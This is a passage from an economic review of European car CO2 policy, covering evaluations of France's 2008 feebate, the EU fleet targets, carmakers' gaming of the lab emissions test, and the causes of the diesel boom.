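Three evaluations of the 2008 scheme found that new cars emitted less CO2 per kilometre, but they differ on total emissions and on whether France was better off. The OECD working paper *Are environmental tax policies beneficial* (Teusch and Braathen, 2019) built on the results of D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues, while Durrmeyer used a separate model.

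| | D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues | Durrmeyer | Teusch and Braathen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra new cars sold | 13.2% | 1.9% | 13% |
| Driving counted | one quarter, plus a long-run scenario | one year | 15 years |
| CO2 from making cars | included | left out | included |
| NOx | left out | official figures | only from extra driving |
| Value of a tonne of CO2 | €32 | €40 | €60 |
| Change in total CO2 | up 168,000 tonnes a quarter | between 39,000 tonnes down and 12,000 up, per year | down 4.8 million tonnes over the cars' lifetimes |
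| Net effect on welfare | not estimated | gain of €115–119 million | loss of about €3.3 billion |

D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues compared sales from March to May 2008 with those from September to November 2007, leaving out the months when buyers rushed to avoid fees or waited for rebates. They combined records of every new car registration with a 2007 national travel survey, which showed how far different people drove. From these they estimated what people would have bought without the scheme. They also estimated that a 10% cut in fuel cost per kilometre led to nearly 6% more driving.

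They then split the change in CO2 into its causes. The long-run column shows quarterly emissions after every car in France has been replaced under the 2008 rules.

| Cause | March–May 2008 (thousand tonnes) | Long run, per quarter (thousand tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers choose lower-CO2 cars | −80 | −895 |
| Cheaper driving leads to more driving | +6 | +496 |
| More cars in use | +10 | +1,691 |
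| Making the extra cars | +232 | +232 |
| Owners keep some cars for less time and others for longer | – | −495 |
| Total | +168 | +1,030 |

Car manufacturing accounts for the entire short-run increase. D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues assumed that making a car emits 5.5 tonnes of CO2 for each tonne the car weighs. In the long run, total car emissions rise by about 9%, or by 14% if the scheme does not affect how long people keep their cars. In the journal version, *The environmental effect of green taxation* (2014), they again judged the environmental effect to be negative.

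Teusch and Braathen reversed the result by counting emissions from the cars sold in 2008 over 15 years. Building a car emits CO2 once, but a more efficient car saves fuel for as long as it runs. They also attributed half of the 80,000-tonne saving to manufacture, because building smaller cars emits less CO2. On the rounded figures above, that leaves a driving saving of about 24,000 tonnes per quarter for each quarter's sales. Four quarters of sales, driven for 60 quarters, save 240 times as much, or about 5.8 million tonnes. Subtracting about 0.8 million tonnes for manufacture leaves 5 million, close to their own estimate of 4.8 million.

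This calculation depends on what happened to the extra cars. D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues assumed that in the short run many of them replaced older, less efficient cars, so the extra cars added only 10,000 tonnes of driving emissions per quarter. Teusch and Braathen kept that figure constant for 15 years. But many of the old cars would not have lasted that long, and their owners would have bought more efficient ones anyway.

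In the long-run scenario, at the other extreme, the extra sales permanently increase the number of cars in France by 13%, or by 8% if owners replace rebated cars sooner. D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues argue that this is not wholly unrealistic because the share of households with at least two cars had risen from 16.5% in 1980 to 35.8% in 2008. Even so, a permanent rise of that size is a lot to expect from rebates of a few hundred euros. Insee, the French statistics office, which published the working paper, calls the long-run case purely theoretical because the government soon tightened the schedule.

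The number of extra cars is also in dispute. Durrmeyer's estimate, about 23,000 cars, is a seventh as large in percentage terms as that of D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues, because it covers only the effect of the rebates and fees on prices. D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues attributed to the scheme almost everything that changed in demand after allowing for fuel costs, including any new enthusiasm for low-CO2 cars. They point out that the rebate was less than 5% of the price of a typical car in the 101–120 g/km band, too little to explain such a large shift. Durrmeyer objects that only the timing connects the change in tastes to the scheme.

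As a check, D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues repeated their analysis as if the scheme had begun a year earlier and found no significant effect on CO2. They are therefore unlikely to have mistaken an ordinary yearly trend for an effect of the scheme, but the check cannot rule out the influence of some other change in early 2008.

In Durrmeyer's model, the average CO2 figure of new cars falls by 1.6%, but their total emissions rise by 12,000 tonnes a year because people buy more of them. If all the extra buyers were replacing old cars, there would be a net saving of 39,000 tonnes. Durrmeyer's central estimate is a saving of about 28,000 tonnes a year.

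That estimate leaves out the emissions from making the cars. At 5.5 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of car, making 23,000 cars of 1.2 tonnes each would emit about 150,000 tonnes, which would take more than five years of savings to offset. By this calculation, the scheme probably raised total CO2 in 2008 even if few people bought extra cars. Whether it saved CO2 in the long run depends on how long the old cars would otherwise have stayed on the road.

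### The effect on NOx

Of the three evaluations, only Durrmeyer's estimates how switching between petrol and diesel affected air pollution. Across all French cars, a lower CO2 figure goes with higher NOx, because diesels have lower CO2 and higher NOx than petrol cars. But among cars that use the same fuel, lower CO2 goes with slightly lower NOx. The effect of a CO2 scheme on NOx therefore depends on whether buyers switch fuel or choose a more efficient car with the same fuel.

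In Durrmeyer's model, the scheme led few buyers to change fuel. It raised the diesel share from 70.5% to 71%, average NOx from new cars by 0.5% and average particle emissions by 0.3%. Petrov and Ryan estimated that the original Irish reform raised the diesel share by 18 to 26 percentage points. French buyers had a smaller incentive to switch, and most of them were already buying diesels.

The NOx estimate may be too low, since it also covers only the effect of prices. After adjusting for differences between municipalities, Durrmeyer found that the diesel share rose by 5.5 percentage points in 2008, well above its earlier trend. If the scheme changed people's tastes as well as prices, it caused more of that rise, and more NOx, than estimated.

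Average NOx emissions from new cars rose most where the air was already worst, by almost 1% in the Paris area compared with about 0.4% in towns with fewer than 20,000 inhabitants. Buyers in rich and densely populated places had been less likely to choose diesels, so more of them could switch.

Durrmeyer estimated each car's NOx from official French and British data, which reflect laboratory tests. If diesels emitted four times as much on the road as in the tests, the percentage increase in NOx would hardly change, because diesels already produced nearly all the NOx from new cars, but the extra tonnes would roughly quadruple.

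### Gains and losses in euros

In Durrmeyer's central case, car buyers gain €172 million and carmakers €157 million, while the state loses €212 million, a modelled figure that covers only purchases by households. After small adjustments for pollution, the net gain is €118 million. French carmakers' profits rise by €158 million, slightly more than those of the whole industry, because some foreign companies' profits fall (Daimler's, for example, by €13.5 million). The net gain therefore depends on counting extra profits for Renault and for PSA, the maker of Peugeot and Citroën, as a benefit to society.

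The gain also depends on the cost of raising taxes. Taxes discourage some useful activity, so taking €1 from taxpayers can cost society more than €1. Teusch and Braathen put the cost at €1.42 for each euro raised. Applying that to Durrmeyer's figure for the deficit would reduce the gain to about €29 million.

Even if all the extra buyers were new drivers, the added local pollution in this calculation would cost only €1.3 million, including €0.9 million for NOx. That figure covers a single year of driving, while buyers and carmakers receive their gains once, at the sale. Over 15 years, and with four times the official NOx emissions, the cost would be about €57 million before discounting, or half of the net gain.

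Durrmeyer's mileage assumption works in the other direction, probably exaggerating the extra driving and its pollution. In the model, diesels cover 17,000 km a year and petrol cars 10,000 km, the French averages at the time. But diesels suit people who already drive a lot, as Hennessy and Tol's break-even calculation for Ireland shows, and someone who chooses a diesel only because of a €700 rebate is unlikely to drive 7,000 km more.

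The €3.3 billion loss that Teusch and Braathen estimate comes mostly from extra traffic. They value the CO2 saving at €212 million and the congestion, accidents, noise, road wear and air pollution from additional driving at about ten times as much. They also include the fuel tax that the state loses when cars use less fuel. The total revenue loss, including the added cost of raising taxes, is about €1.5 billion.

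Teusch and Braathen's study is weak evidence that diesel's growth did harm, because it assumes that a car from 2008 pollutes as much per kilometre as the average car already on the road. Replacing petrol cars with diesels therefore adds nothing to their total, and their traffic and pollution costs come only from extra driving. More than a third of that driving occurs because the cars are cheaper to run. The rest comes from the 13% rise in sales, and would be far smaller with Durrmeyer's figure of 1.9%. Teusch and Braathen's results range from a loss of €6.2 billion under the most pessimistic assumptions to a small gain under the most favourable. They present the work as a demonstration of method, limited to the scheme's first year, rather than a verdict on the French policy.

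### Schemes that penalise diesel

Durrmeyer also tested whether another schedule could have achieved the same average CO2 figure, at the same cost to the state, with less NOx. The alternatives have no steps. Each has a pivot point, and the payment grows with a car's distance from it:

fee = fee rate × (car's CO2 − pivot), for cars above the pivot

rebate = rebate rate × (pivot − car's CO2), for cars below the pivot

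One version treats both fuels alike, another gives diesels no rebate, and a third halves diesels' rebates and doubles their fees. For each, Durrmeyer searched for the pivot and rates that reduced average emissions most. The table shows these reductions compared with the actual scheme.

| Version | NOx | Particles |
|---|---|---|
| Same rates for both fuels | 2.6% | 3.5% |
| No rebates for diesels | 4.4% | 5.6% |
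| Half the rebate and double the fee for diesels | 4.3% | 5.2% |

These reductions are several times larger than the increases that Durrmeyer attributes to the 2008 scheme. Since average CO2 stays the same, France could have achieved the same CO2 cut without raising NOx.

Among the versions with no rebate for diesels, the one that reduces NOx most has a pivot of 148 g/km, a fee of €20 per gram and a rebate of €61 per gram. In the worked example, the buyer of the petrol car at 149 g/km would pay €20 and the buyer of the diesel at 119 g/km would get nothing, so the diesel's advantage would shrink from €700 to €20. The buyer of a petrol car at 119 g/km would receive €1,769.

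Penalising diesels would raise average emissions of carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel, because petrol cars emit more of both. Carbon monoxide emissions would be about 2% higher than under the actual scheme even in the no-rebate version that keeps them lowest. Durrmeyer puts a low price on unburnt fuel and none on carbon monoxide, for lack of evidence that it directly harms health at these levels.

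A scheme without rebates would also leave car buyers worse off. The version that is best for them would reduce their total benefit from buying cars by 0.3%, and the version that minimises NOx would presumably reduce it more. Durrmeyer does not choose between the schemes, because the choice depends on how much weight a government gives to each pollutant and to buyers.

All these alternatives use a car's fuel type as a proxy for its NOx emissions. They would treat two diesels with the same CO2 figure alike even if one emitted far more NOx, so carmakers would gain nothing by fitting better NOx controls.

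## The EU's CO2 targets for carmakers

Taxes and rebates influence which cars people buy. In 2009 the EU also began to regulate what carmakers sell, setting fleet-average CO2 targets of 130 g/km for 2015 and later 95 g/km. These replaced a voluntary agreement that had fallen short of its goal. The large carmakers met the first target early, but at least half of the improvement in official figures after 2007 did not occur in real driving.

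### From a promise to a law

In 1998 ACEA, the European carmakers' association, promised the European Commission that the average official CO2 emissions of its members' new cars would fall to 140 g/km by 2008, about a quarter less than in 1995. Japanese and Korean carmakers then made the same promise for 2009. The agreement carried no fines and committed only the industry as a whole, so a company that did little could hope that its competitors would do more.

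The Commission's strategy also relied on fuel-use labels and taxes, as Gerlagh, van den Bijgaart and colleagues (2016) explain in *Fiscal Policy and CO2 Emissions of New Passenger Cars in the EU*. But governments set their own car taxes and rejected a 2005 Commission proposal to harmonise them.

Progress under the agreement was slow. *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation* (Reynaert, 2020) uses sales data from seven countries that make up about 90% of the EU market. In this sample, average CO2 emissions hardly changed between 1998 and 2002, then fell by about 6% to 147 g/km in 2007. The average for the whole EU was probably higher, because Reynaert kept only the best-selling brands of the largest carmakers. These brands averaged 126 g/km in 2011, while the whole EU still averaged 132 g/km in 2012, according to *CO2 emissions from new cars in Europe* (Fergusson, 2014),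 a report for Transport & Environment.

In 2007 the Commission announced that it would propose a binding limit. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) kept an overall objective of 120 g/km, but required carmakers to reach only 130 g/km through better vehicle technology and left the rest to other measures. According to a summary by the European Parliament, only 65% of a company's new cars counted towards its average in 2012, so it could leave out its highest emitters. The share rose to 75% in 2013, 80% in 2014 and 100% from 2015. The law also set an objective of 95 g/km for 2020, which lawmakers later partly postponed until 2021.

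### The weight formula and the fine

Heavier cars may emit more. The European Union's formula for 2012 to 2015 gives each new car its own target:

target in g/km = 130 + 0.0457 × (mass in kg − 1,372)

A carmaker's target is the average of these figures over all the new cars it sells in a year. The target is 140 g/km if its cars weigh an average of 1,591 kg, and 120 g/km if they average 1,153 kg.

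A company that missed its target had to pay €5 per car for the first gram of excess, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each one after that. Suppose the maker of the heavier cars sold a million of them with an average official figure of 145 g/km, five grams too many:

fine per car = €5 + €15 + €25 + €95 + €95 = €235

The company would owe €235 million. From 2019 every gram cost €95, which would raise the bill to €475 million.

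Reynaert calculated that a carmaker whose fleet averaged 146 g/km against a target of 130 would have paid €1,280 per car in penalties, or about 6% of the average price. But by 2014 every carmaker in the study had met its full 2015 target.

The weight formula was a compromise between countries that make cars. France and Italy, whose companies sell smaller models, wanted the same limit for everyone. Germany wanted a steeper formula than the one adopted, with the limit rising by 0.06 g/km for each extra kilogram. Reynaert simulated the effect on profits if nobody gamed the test. Under the weight-based target, German carmakers lost €635 million and French carmakers gained €23 million. Under a flat target, German carmakers lost €1,287 million and French carmakers gained €382 million.

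The formula also weakens the incentive to build lighter cars. Removing 100 kg from a car cuts its emissions but also lowers its target by 4.6 g/km, so the maker gets credit only for any reduction beyond that. In principle, carmakers could have added weight to get a looser target, but Reynaert found little sign of this, since average weight rose by only 0.7% between 2007 and 2011.

The law made other concessions, according to the European Commission. Companies could form a pool and meet a joint target, and they could earn credits for "eco-innovations", which save fuel in ways the test doesn't measure. For a limited period, cars with very low CO2 figures earned "super-credits", so each counted as more than one car in the average.

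### Why diesel helped carmakers comply

Carmakers already sold diesel versions of most European models, with lower CO2 figures than the petrol versions. The weight formula added to this advantage, because diesel engines are heavier.

A petrol car that emits 150 g/km and weighs 1,372 kg is 20 g/km above its target. A diesel version that emits 15% less and weighs 100 kg more would emit 127.5 g/km, which is 7 g/km below its target of 134.6. For a company well above its fleet target, selling the diesel instead would reduce the fine by 27 × €95, or about €2,600. That is more than the roughly $1,000 of extra emission controls that a small diesel needed to meet Euro 6, although the engine also costs more.

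Even so, diesel's share of sales in Reynaert's data was 56% in both 2007 and 2011, so carmakers did not reduce their average CO2 in those years by selling a larger proportion of diesels. They may have relied on keeping the share high, since losing diesel customers would have raised their averages.

Countries could achieve low average CO2 emissions without a high diesel share. The Netherlands and Denmark taxed diesel cars more heavily than petrol cars and had some of the lowest diesel shares in the EU, but in 2013 they had the lowest and fourth-lowest average CO2 emissions, at 109 and 113 g/km.

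### The waterbed effect

The fleet target covers a company's sales across the EU. If a national tax leads people in one country to buy cars with lower CO2 figures, the company can sell cars with higher figures elsewhere and still comply. Gerlagh and colleagues call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down on one part of a waterbed makes another part rise.

Suppose a carmaker sells a million cars a year in the EU and exactly meets a target of 130 g/km. One country then introduces a CO2 tax, and the average for the 100,000 cars the company sells there falls to 120 g/km. Its other 900,000 cars can then average 131.1 g/km, which keeps the company's EU-wide average at 130 g/km. If the tax also leads people to choose lighter cars, the company's target falls, so higher emissions from its other cars can offset only part of the reduction.

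The waterbed effect occurs only when a target constrains the carmaker, so it matters more when targets are tight. A carmaker already below its limit gains nothing from extra room under it, and the EU rules did not let it save the surplus for later years. There was no binding target before 2012, so the effect cannot have cancelled the CO2 savings from cars sold in the first years of the Irish and French reforms.

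Differences between countries grew once the target took effect. Fergusson found that national CO2 averages converged from 2005 to 2011 and then moved apart. In 2013 CO2 fell by 8% in the Netherlands but by only about 2% in Sweden, Poland and Estonia. Fergusson attributes the differences mainly to national taxes. The waterbed effect would also produce such differences, but taxes could have caused them without carmakers shifting sales.

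Gerlagh and colleagues conclude that once the EU has fixed a ceiling, different national CO2 taxes bring social costs with no clear economic gain. In a country whose tax encourages diesel, those costs include air pollution from the extra NOx, which remains even if higher CO2 emissions elsewhere cancel the country's CO2 saving.

### How carmakers lowered the official figure

Before the laboratory test, the tester lets the car coast to measure how much the air and the tyres slow it. The laboratory then sets its rollers to reproduce this resistance, called the road load, so a car that coasts more easily uses less fuel in the test.

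Carmakers could run the coasting test on a car that differed from the ones they sold. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) cites reports that they taped over gaps in the bodywork, removed side mirrors and roof racks, overinflated the tyres, and took out optional equipment to reduce weight. European rules did not expressly forbid such changes, while American rules specified the test car in much more detail. The testing companies depended on carmakers for their income and had little reason to object.

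The laboratory test gave carmakers other ways to lower their official CO2 figures. The ICCT (2012) lists the permitted tolerances in vehicle weight, temperature and gear-change timing among the likely reasons official figures had become less realistic. A warm engine, for example, uses less fuel because its oil is thinner and there is less friction. Because every test followed the same sequence of speeds, engineers could also tune an engine to use little fuel at exactly those speeds.

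Much of this was probably legal, but putting tape and hard tyres on a test car does not reduce the CO2 emissions of the cars people buy.

### The gap between the test and the road

The table shows how far on-road CO2 emissions exceeded the official figures. The best-known measurements come from the ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* series. The 2012 study used fuel records German drivers posted online and road tests by the ADAC. The ICCT's 2017 and 2019 studies combined data from eight countries. Transport & Environment (2013) gives separate figures for Germany, and Reynaert and Sallee used data from Dutch fuel cards.

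| Source | Data | Early gap | Later gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCT, 2012 | 28,000 driver reports and tests of 1,200 models | 8% (2001) | 21% (2011) |
| Transport & Environment | Germany | 7% (2001) | 23% (2011) |
| ICCT, 2015 | about 0.6 million vehicles | 8% (2001) | 40% (2014) |
| ICCT, 2017 | about 1.1 million vehicles | 9% (2001) | 42% (2016) |
| ICCT, 2019 | about 1.3 million vehicles | 8% (2001) | 39% (2017) |
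| Reynaert and Sallee | 266,000 Dutch company-car drivers | about 12% (1998) | almost 55% (2014) |

The ICCT revised its estimates as it added data. It first put the gap for 2016 at 42%, but its next edition put the gap for 2017 at 39%, almost unchanged from the year before. The gap had therefore stopped growing shortly before a new laboratory test began to replace the NEDC in 2017.

According to Fergusson's figures, new cars in the EU officially averaged 127 g/km of CO2 in 2013, already below the target for 2015. Their emissions on the road were 31% higher, at about 166 g/km.

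The NEDC was gentler than ordinary driving and left out air conditioning, so some gap between test and on-road emissions was inevitable, and a constant gap would not be evidence of gaming. But the gap grew while the cycle stayed the same, so the cars, the way carmakers tested them or the way people drove must have changed.

Reynaert and Sallee's data make driving habits an unlikely explanation. Drivers entered their odometer reading whenever they bought fuel, so dividing the litres by the distance since the last fill-up gave each car's fuel use on the road. After removing unreliable entries, Reynaert and Sallee had 24 million purchases from 2004 to 2015. Because people drove cars of different ages in the same year, they could separate changes in the cars from changes in traffic, weather or fuel prices. Depending on the method, the gap for cars released in 2014 was 34 to 46 percentage points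 larger than for the oldest cars in the data.

The gap grew at every carmaker, and by similar amounts across models. It did not grow faster for diesels, as it should have if people had started driving less carefully because fuel-efficient cars were cheap to run. Company-car drivers may use more fuel than other drivers, which could help explain why the Dutch gap is so large, but it would explain the gap's growth only if the difference between the two groups had also grown.

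It is harder to say which policy carmakers were responding to. The gap began to grow quickly around 2007, when the Commission announced the fleet target, but several countries introduced CO2-based taxes at about the same time. The incentives became much stronger after 2007, although Reynaert and Sallee are not quite right that no European policy depended directly on these ratings before then. Britain had taxed cars by CO2 since 2001.

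### How much was technology and how much was gaming

Carmakers could reduce their average official CO2 by changing prices to sell more of their low-CO2 models, making cars smaller or less powerful, improving the technology, or gaming the test. Reynaert tried to measure each of these. Between 2007 and 2011 average official CO2 fell by 14%, but the average car became slightly heavier, larger and more powerful, which leaves better technology and gaming as the explanations for the fall.

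To separate these, Reynaert compared cars with similar characteristics across years:

log of CO2 = year effect + effects of power, weight and size

Reynaert estimated how much less CO2 a car emits than one of the same size and power from the year before, using first official CO2 figures and then on-road figures from the Dutch fuel cards. After 2007, the yearly improvement rose by about 2.4 percentage points in the official figures but only about 0.7 points on the road. Reynaert therefore attributes about 30% of the extra improvement in the official figures to better technology and 70% to gaming.

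The 70% figure applies only to the acceleration after 2007, since cars had already been improving slowly. Technical progress as a whole cut official CO2 emissions by 3.9% a year from 2008 to 2011 but on-road emissions by only 1.5%, so about 60% of the official improvement did not occur on the road. Reynaert and Sallee, whose data run to 2014, put this share at around 65%, and Fergusson puts it at about half.

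These shares are approximate because Reynaert had on-road data for only about a quarter of the car versions in the study. The method also counts any improvement in the test that doesn't appear on the road as gaming, even if the carmaker fitted the technology in good faith. For instance, a system that switches the engine off when the car stops saves more fuel in a test with long stops than on a motorway.

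Reynaert then built a model of the car market to estimate what the target achieved. The results below are for one year's new cars over their lifetimes, compared with having no target. Reynaert values CO2 at €28 a tonne. The last column also includes benefits from less traffic and from fuel savings that buyers underestimate.

| Case | Cut in on-road CO2 | Car buyers | Carmakers' profits | Value of CO2 saved | Overall |
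|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual target, 70% gaming, buyers aware of it | 4.9% | −€2.6 bn | −€0.6 bn | €0.3 bn | +€0.9 bn |
| Actual target, 70% gaming, buyers fooled | 3.8% | −€2.6 bn | −€0.1 bn | €0.3 bn | −€1.1 bn |
| Actual target, no gaming | 12.6% | −€4.5 bn | −€1.0 bn | €0.9 bn | +€2.9 bn |
| Flat target of 130 g/km, no gaming | 11.7% | −€7.6 bn | −€1.0 bn | €0.8 bn | −€2.1 bn |

In Reynaert's model, gaming reduced the policy's effect by around three-fifths, from a 12.6% cut to 4.9%. Reynaert compares the 4.9% with the EU's aim of 18%, which overstates the shortfall. The 18% is measured from 2007, whereas the 4.9% excludes a 6% improvement that the model assumes would have happened without any target. With that improvement included, the total cut without gaming would have been about 18%.

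The positive overall result for the actual target is fragile because it depends on benefits other than the CO2 saving. Buyers and carmakers lose about ten times what that saving is worth. The largest of the other benefits is €2.2 billion from less traffic, which Reynaert thinks is probably an upper limit.

Reynaert also argues that the weight formula encouraged gaming. Under a flat target, a company such as Fiat could comply by selling more of its small cars. Under the weight formula, many of those cars emitted more than their own targets allowed, so selling more of them did not help, and lowering the official figures was more attractive. This is plausible, but the simulations do not show that a flat target would have saved more CO2, because Reynaert compares a flat target without gaming to the actual target with gaming. When neither involves gaming, the weight-based target saves slightly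 more.

### Who gains when carmakers game the test

Car buyers who believe a false CO2 figure spend more on fuel than they expect. Transport & Environment estimated that the gap added around €2,000 to a German car's fuel costs over its lifetime. Reynaert and Sallee nevertheless conclude that buyers probably gained from gaming overall, because meeting the target honestly would have made cars more expensive.

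In their model, gaming affects buyers in two ways. It leads some to choose the wrong car, or to buy one when they otherwise would not have. It also changes prices. Without a target, gaming raises prices because a car that appears more efficient can sell for more. When there is a target, gaming also saves carmakers the cost of complying, and they pass part of the saving on to buyers.

Reynaert and Sallee simulated the Dutch car market of 2007 with a required CO2 cut of 5%, which carmakers met entirely by gaming. They assumed that the false figures fooled every buyer. The effect of gaming depends on what carmakers would have done instead.

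| What honest carmakers would have done | Loss from wrong choices, per household | Effect of prices | Net effect of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because there is no target | −€17 | −€7 | −€24 |
| Changed prices to sell more low-CO2 cars | −€17 | +€232 | +€215 |
| Fitted cheap technology | −€17 | −€358 | −€375 |
| Fitted technology that costs about what buyers would pay for it | −€17 | +€90 | +€73 |
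| Fitted technology that becomes steadily more expensive | −€16 | +€142 | +€126 |

The €215 gain assumes that honest carmakers would have complied through pricing, which would have raised the median car price by €1,860. But Reynaert's study found that carmakers hardly used prices to comply, so the cases in which they add technology are more relevant. Buyers gain in two of these cases and lose heavily in the third. If engineers' low cost estimates were right, gaming deprived buyers of technology that would have saved them more in fuel than it cost. Reynaert and Sallee still concluded in the published 2021 version that buyers gain.

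Everyone else bears the cost of the extra CO2. Using a price of $40 a tonne, Reynaert and Sallee value the difference between official and real CO2 savings across Europe at $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014. Governments that taxed cars by their official CO2 figures also collected less tax than they would have with accurate ones.

Carmakers had a strong incentive to join in. A company that gamed while its competitors stayed honest would raise its profits by 20% without a target and by 38% with one, before any legal costs. If all its competitors gamed, a company that stayed honest would lose 10% of its profits without a target and 16% with one.

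## How much of the diesel boom CO2 policy caused

Diesels rose from about a tenth of new cars in Europe at the end of the 1980s to more than half by 2006. Most CO2 taxes and targets came later, so they cannot explain most of that rise. Better engines, cheap diesel fuel and lenient NOx limits were already helping diesels. CO2 taxes then added a lot to the diesel share in Ireland and Norway, but much less in Europe as a whole.

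### Growth before the CO2 taxes

In the table below, the figure for the end of the 1980s comes from Miravete, Moral and Thurk (2018), *Fuel Taxation, Emissions Policy, and Competitive Advantage*, and the 2005 figure comes from Linn (2014), *Explaining the Adoption of Diesel Fuel Passenger Cars in Europe*. The 1994 and 2006 figures come from Posada Sanchez and colleagues, and the 2007 and 2011 figures, which cover seven countries, come from Reynaert. The sources cover different groups of countries, so small changes from one row to the next mean little.

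| Year | Diesel share of new cars | Examples of CO2 policies introduced |
|---|---|---|
| End of the 1980s | almost 10% | – |
| 1994 | about 23% | – |
| 1998 | – | Carmakers' voluntary agreement |
| 2001–2002 | – | Britain's annual tax and company-car tax |
| 2005 | about 50% | – |
| 2006 | above 50% | French tax on company cars |
| 2007 | 56% | Norway's registration tax |
| 2008 | – | French feebate, Irish car taxes |
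| 2009 | – | EU law on fleet targets |
| 2011 | 56% | – |

Diesel's share of new cars peaked around 2011 and 2012. Of the 46-point rise up to 2011, about 40 points came by 2006, before Norway, France and Ireland changed their taxes on car buyers. The overall share then barely moved while CO2 taxes spread, although the recession may have hidden some of their effect by discouraging people from buying diesels, which cost more than petrol cars.

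Diesel's share of cars in use grew more slowly than its share of new car sales. In 13 countries studied in *Car usage, CO2 emissions and fuel taxes in Europe* (Marrero, Rodríguez-López and González, 2019), diesels rose from 16.5% of all cars in use in 1998 to 42.4% in 2015.

The 1998 voluntary agreement is harder to rule out as a cause, because it gave carmakers a reason to promote diesels during the years of fastest growth. It also applied across the EU at once, so comparing member states cannot isolate its effect.

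### Better engines

In 1989 Volkswagen introduced a new kind of diesel engine in the Audi 100. A turbocharger forced extra air into the cylinders, and electronically controlled injectors sprayed fuel directly into them. Miravete and colleagues describe the engine as quieter, cleaner and more reliable than earlier diesels, with the same advantage in fuel economy. Other European carmakers soon copied it.

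Spanish buyers switched to diesel quickly even though Spain had no CO2-based car tax. Diesel's share rose from 13% in 1991 to 54% in 2000, faster than in Europe as a whole, and the number of diesel models on sale rose from 43 to 95.

Miravete and colleagues built a model of the Spanish market in which buyers weigh a car's price, size, power and fuel costs, and carmakers set prices in response. They also let buyers' taste for diesels change over time. In 2000, diesels brought in 59% of European carmakers' profits in Spain. In the model, that share would have been 14% if buyers had liked diesels no more than they did in 1991.

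The model does not measure engine quality separately, so its trend in taste includes anything that made diesels steadily more attractive. Better engines are the obvious explanation, but the trend would also include the effect of buyers seeing more diesels on the road.

### Cheaper diesel fuel

Europe's lower duty on diesel fuel dates from the 1970s. After the 1973 oil crisis, the European Economic Community agreed common principles for taxing fuel, meant to help hauliers and farmers. In the 1990s, Spain charged duty of 32 cents a litre on diesel and 46 cents on petrol. Because diesel cars also had better fuel economy, the average one could travel 63% farther on a euro of fuel than a comparable petrol car.

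Diesel cars were not most popular in the countries where fuel taxes favoured diesel most. Linn compared seven countries in continental Europe from 2002 to 2010. The Dutch tax on petrol was about 67% higher than the tax on diesel, while the Spanish tax was only about 30% higher, but diesels were far more popular in Spain. Britain taxed the two fuels equally, and its diesel share still grew.

To find out why diesel was more popular in some countries than others, Linn estimated how buyers chose between the petrol and diesel versions of the same car. Differences in buyers' willingness to pay for fuel economy explained nearly all of the variation, except in the Netherlands, where car taxes mattered. Fuel prices explained very little, and so did differences in the cars on offer, since carmakers sold much the same models everywhere. The estimates do not explain why buyers in some countries valued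 fuel economy more, but longer driving distances are one possibility.

Fuel duty does not explain the timing either. Marrero and colleagues used a model of the whole economy to test what could have raised diesel's share of cars in use from 19% in 2000 to 42% in 2015. Changing fuel taxes to their 2015 levels had no effect on the share, because diesel's tax advantage had narrowed slightly. Removing a 20% purchase tax from diesels but not petrol cars raised the share to 21%, and improvements in fuel economy added nothing. On this estimate, tax changes explain at most 2 of the 23 percentage points, or about 8%.

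They attribute about 70% of the rise to buyers' preferences and 20% to more productive diesel manufacturing. But they had no data on either and chose values that made the model match what happened, so the percentages only divide up the part of the rise that taxes and fuel economy didn't explain.

The 8% is probably too low as well. Exempting diesels from a 20% purchase tax would be a larger advantage than Ireland's reform gave them, and that reform raised diesel's share of new cars by 18 to 26 percentage points. Buyers seem to respond to purchase taxes much more than they do in this model.

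### Lenient NOx limits

The United States set stricter NOx limits for diesels than Europe did. Volkswagen and Mercedes stopped selling diesels in the United States in 1993 and 1994, as limits there tightened.

Miravete and colleagues used their model to estimate Spain's diesel share under policies less favourable to diesel. In one case, the government taxes diesel fuel as heavily as petrol. In the other two, a stricter NOx limit makes diesels 6.8% less fuel-efficient, and in one of these it also requires equipment that adds €3,300 to the cost of each car.

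| Policy | 1991 | 1995 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual policies | 12.8% | 32.9% | 53.7% |
| Equal fuel duty | 7.5% | 21.2% | 45.4% |
| Stricter NOx limit, no extra cost | 10.6% | 28.6% | 50.4% |
| Stricter NOx limit, €3,300 extra cost | 7.8% | 23.8% | 44.9% |

Favourable fuel duty and lenient NOx limits made diesels more common in every year from 1991 to 2000, but did not cause most of the boom. The diesel share rose by 41 percentage points over that period. It would still have risen by 38 points with equal duty on diesel and petrol, and by 37 points with a stricter NOx limit that was more expensive to meet.

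The €3,300 is based on the cost of retrofitting old vehicles, which is much higher than the cost of building the equipment into a new design. The ICCT later estimated that all the emission controls on a small Euro 6 diesel cost about $1,400. But Miravete and colleagues acknowledge that equipment able to remove enough NOx did not exist for years. An American-style limit in the early 1990s might have kept most diesels off the market, as it did in the United States. If so, the effect would have been far larger than in the table.

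The simulation also holds the range of cars on sale fixed. If diesel fuel had never been cheap, fewer filling stations might have sold it and carmakers might have invested less in diesel engines. In the long run, fuel duty may therefore have raised diesel's share by more than the eight points the simulation attributes to it in 2000.

Miravete and colleagues were mainly interested in trade. European companies made 75 of the 95 diesel models on sale in Spain in 2000, while Asian carmakers competed mostly with petrol cars. If diesel and petrol had been subject to equal fuel duty, European carmakers' profits would have been 10% lower that year, and imports would have taken 13.3% of the market instead of 11.8%.

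They then calculated the import tariff that would have kept imports at their actual share without the policies that favoured diesel. For 2000, it was about 25%, compared with an official tariff of 10.3%. They claim that the policies had the effect of protecting European carmakers, not that governments intended this.

In *Innovation, Emissions Policy, and Competitive Advantage*, an earlier version of their paper, Miravete, Moral Rincón and Thurk credited emissions policy, "not preferential fuel taxes", with making the spread of diesels possible. In the 2018 version, they found that both mattered by similar amounts. The split between the two causes evidently depends on details of the model.

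### Company cars

About half of new cars in Europe were company cars, according to Gerlagh and colleagues. Employees who use one privately pay income tax on the benefit but often don't pay for the fuel, so tax rules can affect their choice of car more than running costs do.

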